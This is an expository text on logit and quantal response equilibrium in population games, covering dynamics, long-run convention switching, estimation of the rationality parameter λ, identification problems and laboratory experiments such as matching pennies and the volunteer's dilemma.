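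The stock can stay constant between 0 and 1 only if exactly 55.6% of the population cooperates. For λ below 0.365, choices are so random that less than that share cooperates, and the resource collapses. For λ from 0.365 to 5.68, the stock settles at 0.61 − 0.22/λ, which is 0.50 at λ = 2 and 0.57 at λ = 5.

This equilibrium loses stability and cycles begin at λ = 5.68, where r, calculated with the stock held fixed, reaches 1. At that stock, cooperation reinforces itself, with g rising by 0.71 for each unit of x. In the convention game, one standard starts to become more common than the other at r = 1. But here, as cooperation spreads, the stock grows and defecting becomes more attractive, so cooperation falls until the shrinking stock makes it worthwhile again.

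Paarporn proves that the equilibrium loses stability at this value and gives a formula for it. He relies on simulations to show that the cycles are stable. In the simulations, the cycles grow with λ and disappear at about λ = 7.84. At λ = 7.75, some starting points lead to a cycle and others to collapse of the resource. Above 7.84, the resource collapses from every starting point he tried. At λ = 8, fewer than 3% of people cooperate after the collapse, and the rest have little reason to start cooperating.

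If people instead imitate successful others, as in the replicator equation, the resource always collapses under the same payoffs. Preventing collapse therefore requires some precision but not too much, because people who respond sharply to current payoffs overuse the resource as it recovers and then have no reason to restore it once it is exhausted.

### People who look ahead

In *mean field games*, people plan ahead instead of revising their actions short-sightedly. Each person has their own state, such as healthy or infected, and plans a sequence of decisions, taking the population's future path as given. In equilibrium, the plans produce that path. When people plan imprecisely, the logit rule applies to an action's current and future value instead of its current payoff alone. Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2026), in *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality*, study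 such planners when they are unsure of the population's starting state. In their example, people use a report of infections to decide whether to quarantine during a disease outbreak. If the report wrongly says that nobody is infected, all planners who trust it go out. Planners who dislike risk consider several possible starting states and give extra weight to the bad ones. Jeloka and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and give conditions under which two methods of computing it converge. Their model also allows measures of spread other than entropy.

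### Chance in finite populations

A finite population never settles in one state, because people keep revising their actions and the logit rule gives every action some chance of being chosen. Over a very long time, the population visits every possible state. The *stationary distribution* gives the long-run share of time it spends in each one.

With two actions, we can calculate this distribution directly. Let k of N people take action 1. The state moves from k to k + 1 when one of the N − k others reconsiders and chooses action 1, and it moves back when one of the k + 1 people taking action 1 reconsiders and chooses action 2. In the long run, the two moves happen equally often. The logit rule makes the odds of the two choices e^(λg), where g is the payoff advantage that a person who allows for their own effect on the state would see. Hence

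(time at k + 1)/(time at k) = e^(λg) (N − k)/(k + 1).

Multiplying these ratios from zero upwards gives the number of ways to pick k people out of N, times e raised to λ times the sum of the advantages. For large N, the number of ways grows like e^(NH) and the sum like Nf, so the time in state x is roughly proportional to

exp(λN[f(x) + H(x)/λ]).

The population spends nearly all of its time where the entropy potential is highest. *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States* (Sandholm, 2006) gives limiting formulas of this kind for two-action games. The formulas take the same form with more actions if the finite game itself has a potential.

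Near a single peak, the variance of the share is the feedback multiplier times x(1 − x)/N, the variance if people chose independently. With 10,000 drivers at λ = 2, the number on road 1 has a standard deviation of about 41, compared with 50 under independent choices. With 10,000 people in the convention game at λ = 1.9, the standard deviation is 224 people instead of 50. The positive feedback that enlarges the response to a subsidy also enlarges random fluctuations.

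### How long a convention lasts

In the convention game at λ = 4, the entropy potential has two equal peaks, at 2.1% and 97.9%, and a valley at the even split. A population settled on one standard can switch to the other only by crossing the valley by chance. Because λ times the height difference between a peak and the valley is 0.33, the time spent in the valley relative to a peak falls like e^(−0.33N), and the average waiting time for a switch grows like e^(0.33N).

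The step-by-step ratios above also give the average time until a population in which everyone uses one standard reaches a state where everyone uses the other:

| Number of people | Average time, in units of one revision per person | If each person reconsiders once a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 215 | 4 years |
| 20 | 5,100 | about a century |
| 50 | about 88 million | 1.7 million years |

If standard 1 has a permanent advantage of 0.1, the two peaks differ in height. The time needed to leave the inferior standard grows like e^(0.16N), and the time needed to leave the better one grows like e^(0.54N). In the long run, the population is therefore far more likely to be at the better standard. But with 100 people, the exponential factor in the time needed to leave the inferior standard is already about seven million.

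Hofbauer and Sandholm prove separate results for the medium run and the long run. In the *medium run*, a large population in any of their three classes of games approaches a set of equilibria and stays nearby for a long but limited time. The set may include an unstable equilibrium if the population starts there. In the *long run*, chance moves the population away from unstable equilibria, and it spends almost all of its time near stable ones, although each visit eventually ends.

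### Which limit comes first

Theorists often describe long-run behaviour when λ and N are both very large, and they can take the two limits in either order. If λ goes to infinity first, mistakes become extremely rare while the population stays finite. If N goes to infinity first, each person keeps making mistakes at a fixed rate as the population grows.

Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, take λ to infinity first. At high λ, the chance that a person picks a worse action is about e^(−λd), where d is the payoff they give up. The chance that the population follows a given path from one convention to another is therefore about e^(−λD), where D is the total payoff people give up along the path. In the convention game, when a share x has already moved to the new standard, the next person to move gives up 1 − 2x. These losses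 total N/4 by the time the population is evenly split, when the old standard stops being better, so the waiting time for a switch grows like e^(λN/4).

With N first, the exponent also contains entropy, because there are many different groups of people who could make up the half that switches. This makes the crossing easier by up to ln 2, or 0.69, per person:

| λ | Exponent per person, N first | Exponent per person, λ first |
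|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 24.3 | 25.0 |

The two exponents are close in percentage terms only when λ is large. At λ = 4, taking the λ limit first gives three times the correct exponent for a large population.

When there are two actions, the order of the limits in λ and N does not affect the long-run prediction of which convention wins. Sandholm (2010) proves this in *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* for the logit rule and a wide class of similar rules, and shows that taking the limits together, in any way, gives the same prediction. The result depends on people responding to payoffs. If they imitate others and occasionally choose at random, the order can matter, as Binmore and Samuelson had shown for games like Hawk-Dove. If the limit in λ is taken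 first, a population that has lost one of its two actions goes without it for a very long time, because nobody is left playing it for others to imitate. If the limit in N is taken first, rare random choices quickly reintroduce the missing action, and the population stays near the mixed equilibrium.

With three or more actions, Sandholm and Staudigl describe it as an open question whether the two orders agree. Their own results for that case cover coordination games with three actions. If such a game has a potential, the population spends most of its time at the convention with the highest potential. Otherwise, the easiest route between two conventions can be indirect. In one of their examples, the payoffs are:

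| | Against action 1 | Against action 2 | Against action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Under the logit rule, the population spends most of its time on action 2, even though action 1 gives the highest payoff when everyone uses it and does better than action 2 against an even split of the two. The first person to switch from action 1 to action 2 loses 7 in payoff, while the first to switch to action 3 loses only 5. People therefore tend to drift from action 1 to action 3 and then to action 2. Leaving action 1 this way takes a time that grows like e^(1.25λN), while leaving action 2 takes a time that grows like e^(1.38λN). If all mistakes were equally likely, regardless of the payoff lost, the population would spend most of its time on action 1 instead.

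Critics object that such predictions take too long to come true in most economic applications, and Sandholm and Staudigl accept that this objection is stronger when both λ and N are large. They propose checking by computer how well the predictions hold at moderate values. In the convention game at λ = 4, chance can change the standard in a group of ten within a few years, but it practically never will in a town, where the standard depends on where the town started and on later changes in payoffs or λ.

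## Estimating the rationality parameter from choice data

So far λ has been a given number. Applying the model to real drivers or app users requires estimating λ from their choices, usually by *maximum likelihood*, which picks the value that makes those choices most probable.

### Maximum likelihood

With fixed payoffs the method has a simple form. If n_i people out of n choose action *i*, the logarithm of the probability of the data is, apart from a constant, the sum of n_i ln p_i over all actions. By the earlier formula for how the probabilities respond to λ, this sum rises with λ at the rate

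n × (observed average payoff − predicted average payoff).

The maximum likelihood estimate of λ is the value at which the logit rule predicts the average payoff that people actually earned. Suppose three actions pay 3, 2.5 and 0, and 60, 30 and 10 people out of 100 choose them. They earn 2.55 on average. The logit rule predicts that average at λ ≈ 0.61, where the predicted shares are 52.6%, 38.9% and 8.5%. These differ from the observed shares because one parameter generally can't fit two independent shares exactly.

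In a population game the probabilities in the sum are the equilibrium shares, which also depend on λ. Suppose we observe 100 drivers from a large population playing the road game, and 60 of them take road 1. The log-likelihood is 60 ln x + 40 ln(1 − x), where x is the equilibrium share at each λ:

| λ | Equilibrium share on road 1 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −69.31 |
| 2 | 0.566 | −67.54 |
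| 4.05 | 0.600 | −67.30 |
| 10 | 0.642 | −67.68 |
| 100 | 0.692 | −69.20 |
| Limit (Nash) | 0.700 | −69.56 |

The likelihood peaks at the λ whose equilibrium share is 60%. With two actions, the equilibrium condition gives this value without a search, as λ = ln(x/(1 − x))/g(x) = 0.405/0.1 = 4.05.

The likelihood is very flat, though. A conventional 95% confidence interval contains every λ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak, and here it runs from about 0.05 to about 110. With 10,000 drivers and the same 60%, it narrows to between 3.3 and 4.9. For large samples the standard error of λ is about

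1 / (|g| × M × √(n x(1 − x))),

where M is the feedback multiplier. Crowding makes λ harder to estimate because the equilibrium share hardly moves when λ changes. In this example M is 0.51, so the standard error is twice what it would be if the two roads had fixed payoffs 0.1 apart. Positive feedback with a multiplier above 1 makes λ easier to estimate.

### Solving for the equilibrium or plugging in observed payoffs

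The table required computing an equilibrium at every λ, but a shortcut avoids this. The analyst puts the observed shares into the payoff functions, treats the resulting payoffs as fixed, and fits λ as in an ordinary decision problem. This is justified because people in a logit equilibrium respond to the true shares, which the observed shares approach as the sample grows. Bland and Turocy (2024) compare the two approaches in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* and credit the shortcut to Bajari and Hortaçsu.

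In the example, the shortcut gives the same estimate. With 60% on road 1, the payoff advantage is 0.1, and a 60% response to that advantage again requires λ = 4.05. But an analyst who treats the advantage as known would report a standard error of 2.0 instead of 4.0, ignoring that a different sample would have given a different advantage. Dynamic games have a related problem. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a standard two-step estimator of this kind is as precise as possible in large samples when a single agent makes the decisions, but not when several agents interact.

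The two methods can also give very different estimates. Suppose 71 of the 100 drivers take road 1. No λ gives an equilibrium share above 70%, so the equilibrium estimate is the Nash limit, with λ infinite. At the observed shares, road 1 was slightly worse than the detour, but most drivers took it anyway. A logit rule can't put more than half the drivers on the worse road, so the shortcut's best fit is an even split, with λ = 0. If the true λ is 100, about 39% of samples of 100 drivers have more than 70 on road 1.

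Bland and Turocy find the sharpest differences in games whose Nash equilibria involve randomisation, and warn that in those games the shortcut can mislead analysts about how well the equilibrium model fits. They argue that solving for the equilibrium is often easier than its reputation suggests. McKelvey and Palfrey tried a grid of λ values, but a computer can instead trace the curve of equilibria and check the likelihood at each point. Most of the computing time goes into calculating how each action's payoff responds to the use of every other action, which is slow in games with many players and actions but takes negligible time in a population game with two actions.

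### Units and stakes

An estimate of λ has the units of one divided by payoff, so 4.05 per ten minutes is the same as 0.405 per minute. This conversion doesn't determine how λ responds to a change in stakes. Suppose all the payoffs in the road game double because the trip is twice as long. If λ stays at 4.05, the share on road 1 rises from 60% to 63%. If drivers' errors also double, λ falls to 2.03 and the share stays at 60%. We cannot tell from data on the original trip which will happen, because multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant leaves the set of logit equilibria unchanged and changes only the value of λ that corresponds to each one. Bland and Turocy prove this scaling result for any finite game.

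Comparing choices across stakes therefore requires a rule for what to hold fixed. One can hold λ fixed, in common units, or hold fixed the product of λ and some measure of the size of payoffs, as Li and colleagues did in comparing road networks. Only data from several stake levels can show which rule is better. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) cites several laboratory studies in which a single noise distribution failed to fit all the games, and in some of these studies the noise appeared to vary with the scale of payoffs.

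### What field data can identify

Outside the laboratory, the payoffs are usually unknown too. Brock and Durlauf's equation for conformity contains the private bias h and the social influence J only as the products βh and βJ. A population with β = 1 and J = 1.5 therefore behaves exactly like one with β = 3, J = 0.5 and a third of the private bias, even though people in the first population care more about conforming and choose more noisily.

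The difference matters to a planner because a bonus that adds 0.1 to h raises βh by 0.1 in the first population and by 0.3 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs a private incentive measured in known units, such as a fee in dollars that varies between people. The response to the fee gives β per dollar, and dividing βJ by that value gives the strength of social influence in dollars.

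One group's average choice does not identify even the products βh and βJ. Suppose 93% of the pupils in a school finish, so that m = 0.86. This fits both a strong private incentive with no social influence (βh = 1.29, βJ = 0) and social influence with no private incentive (βh = 0, βJ = 1.5). If only 7% finish in a second school and private incentives are the same in both, subtracting one school's equation from the other's gives βJ = 1.5. This estimate depends on the assumption of equal private incentives, because the data fit equally well if there is no social influence and the pupils of the second school have a strong reason to leave that the analyst cannot see.

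Some data contain no information about λ even when payoffs are known. In the convention game, an even split between the standards is an equilibrium at every λ, so observing that split is consistent with any value. An analyst who rules out unstable equilibria learns only that λ is at most 2.

### Which equilibrium the data came from

If a game has several logit equilibria at the same λ, each gives its own likelihood, and the analyst must decide which to use. The analyst can search every branch of equilibria and take the best fit, or assume that the population is on the principal branch. A fitting function in Gambit, a software package for game theory, searches only the principal branch.

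The estimate of λ can depend on which equilibrium branch is used. Take the convention game in which standard 1 has an advantage of 0.1, and suppose λ is 3 and the population is stuck on the inferior standard, with 12.4% using standard 1. On the principal branch, standard 1 always has at least half the population, so the best fit is an even split, which gives an estimate of λ = 0. Searching all branches gives the correct value of 3. So does the shortcut with observed payoffs, which doesn't require identifying the branch. At the observed shares, the payoff to standard 1 is lower by 0.652, and dividing the log-odds of −1.955 by −0.652 gives 3.0.

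Pooling data across towns causes a similar error. Suppose that in the symmetric game at λ = 3, half of the towns settle at 92.9% on standard 1 and the other half at 7.1%. The pooled data look like an even split, but fitting each town separately recovers λ = 3. When each town provides only a few observations, the analyst can use a *mixture likelihood*, which averages the probabilities of a town's data under the different equilibria, using weights that the analyst also estimates. The weights describe how often each convention arises, which the equilibrium model does not determine.

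### Populations with different values of λ

All of this assumes that everyone has the same λ. If people differ, as mentioned earlier, the population as a whole does not follow a logit rule. Suppose half the population has λ = 1 and half has λ = 5, and an analyst fits a single λ to their choices between two actions:

| Payoff gap | Share taking the better action | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 2.97 |
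| 1 | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 1.24 |
| 10 | 99.998% | 1.07 |

Suppose half of a population responds more precisely than the other half, the average λ is 3, and we fit a single λ to everyone's choices between two actions. The fitted λ is always below 3. It falls as the payoff gap between the actions grows, because the precise half stops making mistakes and nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the other half. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that the fitted λ behaves this way for any mixture of logit responders who choose between two actions. It approaches the average of the true values as the gap shrinks to zero and the smallest true value as the gap grows. With more than two actions, the bias is common but not certain. In 8,013 simulated games, the fitted λ was below the average in 93%, and across all the games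 it was about 85% of the average.

Golman uses an experiment by Guyer and Rapoport to show how badly a λ fitted at one payoff scale can fit at another. In the experiment, 90% of the participants chose an action that paid 1 more than the other. A single λ of 2.20 fits this exactly, but so does a mixed population in which half have λ = 1.39 and choose correctly 80% of the time, while the other half have λ = 461 and never err. If the payoffs were a hundredth as large, the mixed population would take the better action about 75% of the time, and the fitted λ would be 108.

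In a single game with two actions, one λ fits a population of players with different λs as well as the true mixture does. An analyst can detect the mixture only by comparing games with different payoff gaps. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, developed models of such mixtures. In the first, each player draws a λ from a distribution that everyone knows, and the equilibrium shares are the average of the individual logit responses. If all players have the same λ, this is the ordinary logit equilibrium.

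In their second, truncated model, players underestimate each other. Each player has correct beliefs about the distribution of λ up to a ceiling that rises with the player's own λ, and ignores anyone above it. If the possible values of λ lie on a grid and the gaps between them become very large, everyone except the lowest type plays a best response to the types below. This is the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which people differ in how many steps of reasoning they do. The truncated model suits games that people play once, as Rogers and colleagues suggest. It suits a settled population less well, because drivers who underestimated each other would find the traffic different from what they expected.

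When Rogers and colleagues fitted 17 laboratory games one at a time, they could not reject a λ common to all players in any of them. When they required the same parameters in every game, they rejected a common λ decisively, but letting λ differ across players improved the log-likelihood only from −1,192 to −1,183, compared with −1,329 for uniform random choice. Letting players underestimate each other raised it to −1,164, so mistaken beliefs explained more of the data than differences in λ did.

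### Can the model fit anything?

A good fit is evidence for a model only if the model could have fitted badly. Haile and colleagues prove that if the noise is only required to have a mean of zero, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has positive probability. The same holds if the noise terms must be independent across actions but may follow different distributions, or if they must follow the same distribution but may depend on each other.

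In the second case, suppose action 2 pays 1 more than action 1, but 90% of people take action 1. This can happen if the disturbance for action 2 is drawn evenly from the range −10 to 10, and the disturbance for action 1 is the same number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 10. Both disturbances are then spread evenly over the same range. Action 1's disturbance is higher by 2 nine times in ten, which outweighs its lower payoff, and lower by 18 otherwise, so 90% of people choose action 1. Changing the size of the range produces any other percentage. Haile and colleagues reach the same result with independent disturbances by giving the two actions differently shaped distributions, as in the example of the +2 and −18 disturbances in the section on the logit rule.

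Goeree and colleagues replied to an early draft by defining a *regular* response function, which gives every action a positive probability, changes smoothly with payoffs, raises an action's probability when its payoff rises, and gives better actions higher probabilities than worse ones. Any reasonable noise that is independent and identically distributed across actions produces such a function. They add that nearly all applications already assume such noise and so fall outside the theorem, and that this assumption yields sharp predictions even from a single game.

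In a two-action population game, how precise the model's predictions are depends on the feedback. The earlier argument that the share on road 1 lies between 50% and 70% assumes only that people choose the better road more often. It therefore holds for every regular response function, and a share of 40% or 80% would refute them all. The logit rule predicts the same range, so its exponential formula adds no testable restriction here. In the convention game, the majority standard is always the better one, so any share is a logit equilibrium for some λ, and data from a single population cannot refute the model.

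With three or more actions, a common λ usually restricts the shares to a curve, which is much more demanding. Haile and colleagues accept this but point to a three-action game studied by McKelvey and Palfrey in which the logit rule excludes little beyond what weaker conditions already exclude. They recommend calculating the range of possible predictions for each game before treating a good fit as a success.

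They also propose tests that compare games. If the noise does not change when payoffs do, one can rank the actions by how much their payoffs improved from one game to the other. For every k, the combined share of the k most improved actions must not fall. The test uses payoffs at the observed shares, so it remains valid when payoffs depend on those shares. In the road game before and after roadworks, for example, the share on road 1 should be higher in whichever period its observed advantage was larger. The logit rule with a fixed λ also requires the ratio of the log-odds to the advantage to be the same in both periods.

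These tests are informative only if the analyst holds the noise fixed across games. Goeree and colleagues write that the norm is to use the same model for all treatments, while Haile and colleagues write that most papers estimate a new λ for each treatment. An analyst who estimates a new λ each time gives up most of the logit rule's predictions about the effects of changes in payoffs.

Golman shows that when each person's noise is independent and identically distributed across actions but its distribution differs between people, no single distribution of such noise can generally reproduce their average behaviour in games with enough actions. The average of regular response functions is also regular, so the prediction that better actions are chosen more often still holds in a mixed population. Predictions that rely on one λ or one noise distribution may fail.

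### A value of λ set by learning

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, proposes calculating λ from the game instead of estimating it. He assumes that people learn to judge payoffs more precisely as long as others' behaviour is stable. λ starts at zero and rises in small steps, and after each step everyone repeatedly responds to the current shares until play settles. If play no longer settles at some λ, others' behaviour keeps changing, and learning stops there.

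In the road game, repeated responses by all drivers stop converging at λ ≈ 4.2, where the share on road 1 is 60%, a prediction made without fitting anything to data. If the payoffs double, the limit on λ halves and the share remains 60%, so the rule also determines how λ changes with the stakes. In the convention game with a small advantage for one standard, the path stays stable at every λ, and almost everyone learns to use that standard. Different games should therefore have different values of λ, and Compte sees no reason for the common practice of imposing a single value across games.

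Instability can prevent people from learning even a simple equilibrium. In one of Compte's examples, three actions beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, and a fourth has a payoff of 1 if everyone takes it. The first action has a payoff of θ < 1 against the fourth. When θ is 0.7, learning stops at λ = 2.62, with only 34% of people taking the fourth action. Play is stable again above λ = 7.24, and nearly everyone takes the fourth action when λ is very high, but a population whose λ rises step by step cannot cross the unstable range in between. When θ is 0.49, there is no unstable range, and the population reaches the Nash equilibrium.

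Compte finds that the predictions resemble laboratory behaviour in most of the games he examines, though in the centipede game, where two players decide when to stop a growing pot, people stop earlier than he predicts. For large populations, the main difficulty is his assumption that everyone responds at once. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment raises the limit on λ. If only half the drivers in the road game reconsider in each round, the limit rises from 4.2 to about 13, and the predicted share on road 1 rises from 60% to 65%. If they reconsider at independent moments, as in the logit dynamic, the game is stable at every λ and learning never stops. An analyst who uses his rule therefore needs to know how many people revise their choices at the same time, instead of estimating λ.

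## Experiments with groups

Matching pennies is a two-player game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by mismatching. In 1995, Jack Ochs published an experiment with three versions of the game that differed in one payoff, X, which was 1, 4 or 9. The row player chose Up or Down and the column player chose Left or Right. The row player earned X for Up against Left and 1 for Down against Right, and the column player earned 1 in the other two cases. Sixteen people played each version, always in the same role but with a new random partner each round.

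In the Nash equilibrium, X has no effect on how often row players choose Up. Column players randomise only if Left and Right pay them equally, which requires row players to choose Up half the time. Raising X from 1 to 9 reduces the share of column players choosing Left from 50% to 10%. In the experiment, however, row players chose Up more often when X was higher.

Logit equilibrium predicts this *own-payoff effect*. A higher X makes Up more attractive, so more row players choose it. Column players then move towards Right, which reduces the advantage of Up but does not eliminate it, because noisy column players do not respond sharply enough. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to Ochs's data in 1995, and Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, reproduced their estimates for X = 4. λ is per US cent at 1982 prices, and the Nash equilibrium is 50% Up and 20% Left throughout:

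| Rounds | Observed Up | Observed Left | Fitted λ | Logit Up | Logit Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | no finite value | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The fit is almost exact in rounds 33 to 48. In the first 16 rounds, the model gets the column players about right but predicts too much Up. It still fits those rounds better than coin flips or the Nash equilibrium, with a log-likelihood of −174.8 against −177.4 and −182.2. The last row covers only four rounds, in which both groups chose their worse action more than half the time, which no logit rule can produce. Estimating λ by solving for the equilibrium gives the Nash limit, while the shortcut with observed payoffs gives λ = 0.

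Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria*, a tutorial for the game theory software, gives the model's predictions for the same game at other values of λ. The predicted share choosing Up is 58.7% at λ = 1, 61.8% at λ = 2 and 61.7% at λ = 3, and it returns to 50% as λ goes to infinity. A share of 70% would have been evidence against the logit model at any value of λ.

### Risk aversion and the shape of the noise

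In later experiments, the model again predicted too large an own-payoff effect. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reanalysed four games that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber had run with groups of 12. In game A, a row player earned 90 cents for Up against Left and 10 cents for Down against Right, and a column player earned 10 cents for a mismatch. Row players chose Up 64% of the time, and column players chose Right 77% of the time.

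At those shares, Up paid 12.7 cents more than Down, and 64% chose it, which implies λ = 0.046 cent⁻¹. Right paid 2.8 cents more than Left, and 77% chose it, which implies λ = 0.43 cent⁻¹. No single λ comes close to fitting both groups. The row players behaved as if 90 cents were worth much less than nine times 10 cents.

Goeree and colleagues therefore added risk aversion. They assumed that a payoff of x cents has a utility of x^(1−r) and estimated r along with the noise level. For the four games they found r = 0.43, which makes 90 cents worth about 3.5 times as much as 10 cents. With their estimates, the logit equilibria of the four games are close to the observed averages:

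| Game | Row player's payoffs for the two matches | Column player's payoff for a mismatch | Nash: Up, Left | Observed: Up, Left | Logit with risk aversion: Up, Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 and 10 | 10 | 50%, 10% | 64%, 23% | 66%, 27% |
| B | 90 and 10 | 40 | 50%, 10% | 63%, 25% | 58%, 25% |
| C | 360 and 40 | 40 | 50%, 10% | 59%, 26% | 59%, 23% |
| D | 40 and 10 | 10 | 50%, 20% | 55%, 33% | 60%, 35% |

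Risk aversion also explains why play hardly changed between games B and C, although the row player's payoffs quadrupled. Higher stakes make a logit responder more likely to choose the better option, but concave utility offsets nearly all of this effect because utility rises less than proportionally with payoffs.

Goeree and colleagues ran a further game to separate noise from risk aversion. Each player chose between a safe action, which paid 200 or 160 cents, and a risky one, which paid 370 or 10. They proved that if players are risk-neutral, column players must choose the risky action at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium, including logit. In the experiment, with 68 people in six sessions, column players chose it only 35% of the time, and the safe action was the majority choice in every session. The same people also chose between safe and risky lotteries without an opponent.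 Those choices gave an estimated risk aversion of r = 0.31, and the logit equilibrium with that value was close to the observed play.

The estimate of the risk parameter r was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three sets of matching-pennies data, but the estimated noise level varied. With the highest payoff scaled to a utility of 1, the noise estimates correspond to λ of 100 for Ochs's games, 24 for games A to D and 7 for the safe-and-risky game. Goeree and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures. Only the estimated risk attitudes carried over from one experiment to the next, which limits the use of λ in forecasting.

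In *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) tested quantal response equilibrium without assuming a particular utility function or noise distribution. They had people play many versions of matching pennies with different payoffs. They assumed only that each person's utility function and noise distribution stayed the same across versions, which let them estimate both and still have restrictions to test.

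The data strongly rejected the logit formula. Compared with the logit distribution, the estimated noise had more very small errors, more extremely large ones and fewer of moderate size. It was also biased, as people tended to choose whichever action was at the top of the screen. The test rejected quantal response for 70% of participants under the standard assumptions, but for only 30% when utility and noise were allowed to be flexible. So most of the rejections came from the logit formula and the other standard assumptions rather than from the idea that people respond noisily to payoffs. Hoelzemann and colleagues also simulated players who followed quantal response exactly but had a different utility function or noise distribution from the one the analyst assumed. In these simulations, a test designed to wrongly reject quantal response 5% of the time could do so more than 90% of the time.

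In their results, a curved utility function fit the data clearly better than a straight line with logit noise, but the two fit about equally well with flexible noise. The wrong noise distribution may therefore account for some of the risk aversion in earlier fits. It can't account for all of it, because the lottery choices, which involve no equilibrium, also showed risk aversion.

### Random matching in a pool

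An experimenter who draws a new partner for each person every round turns a two-player game with one role into a small population game. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues apply a single value, λ = 0.4, to three such experiments:

| Game | Nash | Logit at λ = 0.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Andreoni and Miller), share cooperating | 0% | 16% | 10–20% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Cooper and colleagues), share cooperating | 0% | 22% | 20–25% |
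| Battle of the sexes (Cooper and colleagues), share giving way | 25% | 39% | 37% |

In the *battle of the sexes*, two people earn nothing if they make the same choice. If they make different choices, the one who gives way earns 2 and the other earns 6. Giving way becomes less attractive as more people do it, so the game has negative feedback. As in the road game, the observed share of people who give way lies between the Nash share and one half.

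The agreement is impressive for a single value of λ, but Goeree and colleagues chose λ = 0.4 for illustration. They warn that there is no reason to expect a λ from one experiment to work in another with different participants and payments. The prisoner's dilemma is also a weak test, because for any cooperation rate below one half there is a λ that reproduces it.

### The volunteer's dilemma in groups of 2 to 12

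A better test keeps the payoffs fixed and varies the number of players. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, did this with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people over 20 rounds. Everyone earned 1 if at least one member volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and each volunteer paid 0.2.

They fitted one λ to all the group sizes and got 11.0. A textbook chapter that refits the data by Bayesian methods, *Application*, gets 11.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2. These are the predictions:

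| Group size | Share volunteering, Nash | Share volunteering, logit | Chance of no volunteer, Nash | Chance of no volunteer, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Data from groups of three cannot be used to estimate λ, because a 50% volunteer rate is an equilibrium at every value of λ. In the experiment, outcomes without a volunteer became steadily rarer as the group grew from 3 to 12, as the logit model predicts and the Nash equilibrium does not. The average volunteer rate was closer to 50% than the Nash rate was.

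A single λ fits average volunteering across group sizes, but the model does worse on individuals. If everyone in a group of 12 volunteered independently with a probability of 20%, the number of times a person volunteered in 20 rounds would average 4 and have a standard deviation of 1.8. Across the experiment, people differed considerably more than the model implies, with some volunteering often and others hardly ever. Goeree and colleagues extended the model in two ways to allow for this. In one, people get different amounts of satisfaction from volunteering. In the other, they differ in how much they dislike volunteering when someone else has done so too.

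### Groups of about a hundred

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the volunteer's dilemma once, without repetition, with 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia. Groups had 3, 15, 39 or about 100 members. Everyone received 10 euros if anyone volunteered and nothing otherwise, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. A single λ fitted to all the decisions is about 0.24 per euro:

| Group size | Cost in euros | Observed share volunteering | Nash | Logit at λ = 0.24 |
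|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 31% | 29% | 41% |
| 15 | 5 | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| 39 | 5 | 23% | 2% | 23% |
| 103 | 5 | 21% | 0.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 8 | 20% | 11% | 31% |
| 15 | 8 | 11% | 2% | 16% |
| 39 | 8 | 23% | 0.6% | 13% |
| 92 | 8 | 18% | 0.2% | 13% |

The Nash equilibrium predicts behavior in the larger groups badly. It implies that a group of 15 or more has about a one-in-two chance of getting a volunteer when the cost of volunteering is low and a one-in-five chance when it is high, but all 16 such groups had at least one volunteer. Its log-likelihood is about −510, worse than the −449 of a model in which each player decides by coin flip.

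The logit equilibrium reaches about −334, a large improvement. But a rule that ignores payoffs and has everyone volunteer with probability 21% reaches about −332 with the same number of parameters. The logit model fits worse because it predicts too many volunteers in groups of three and predicts that a higher cost deters many people from volunteering in large groups. Kopányi-Peuker found a significant effect of cost only in groups of three.

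People in the one-shot experiment had no chance to learn how others behave, so the assumption of correct beliefs was hard to meet. That may be why the model did better in the 20-round experiment. Choices were also less noisy in the 20-round experiment. Multiplying λ by the gain from having a volunteer gives a unit-free measure, which is higher when there is less noise. It was 8.9 in the 20-round experiment and 2.4 in the one-shot experiment.

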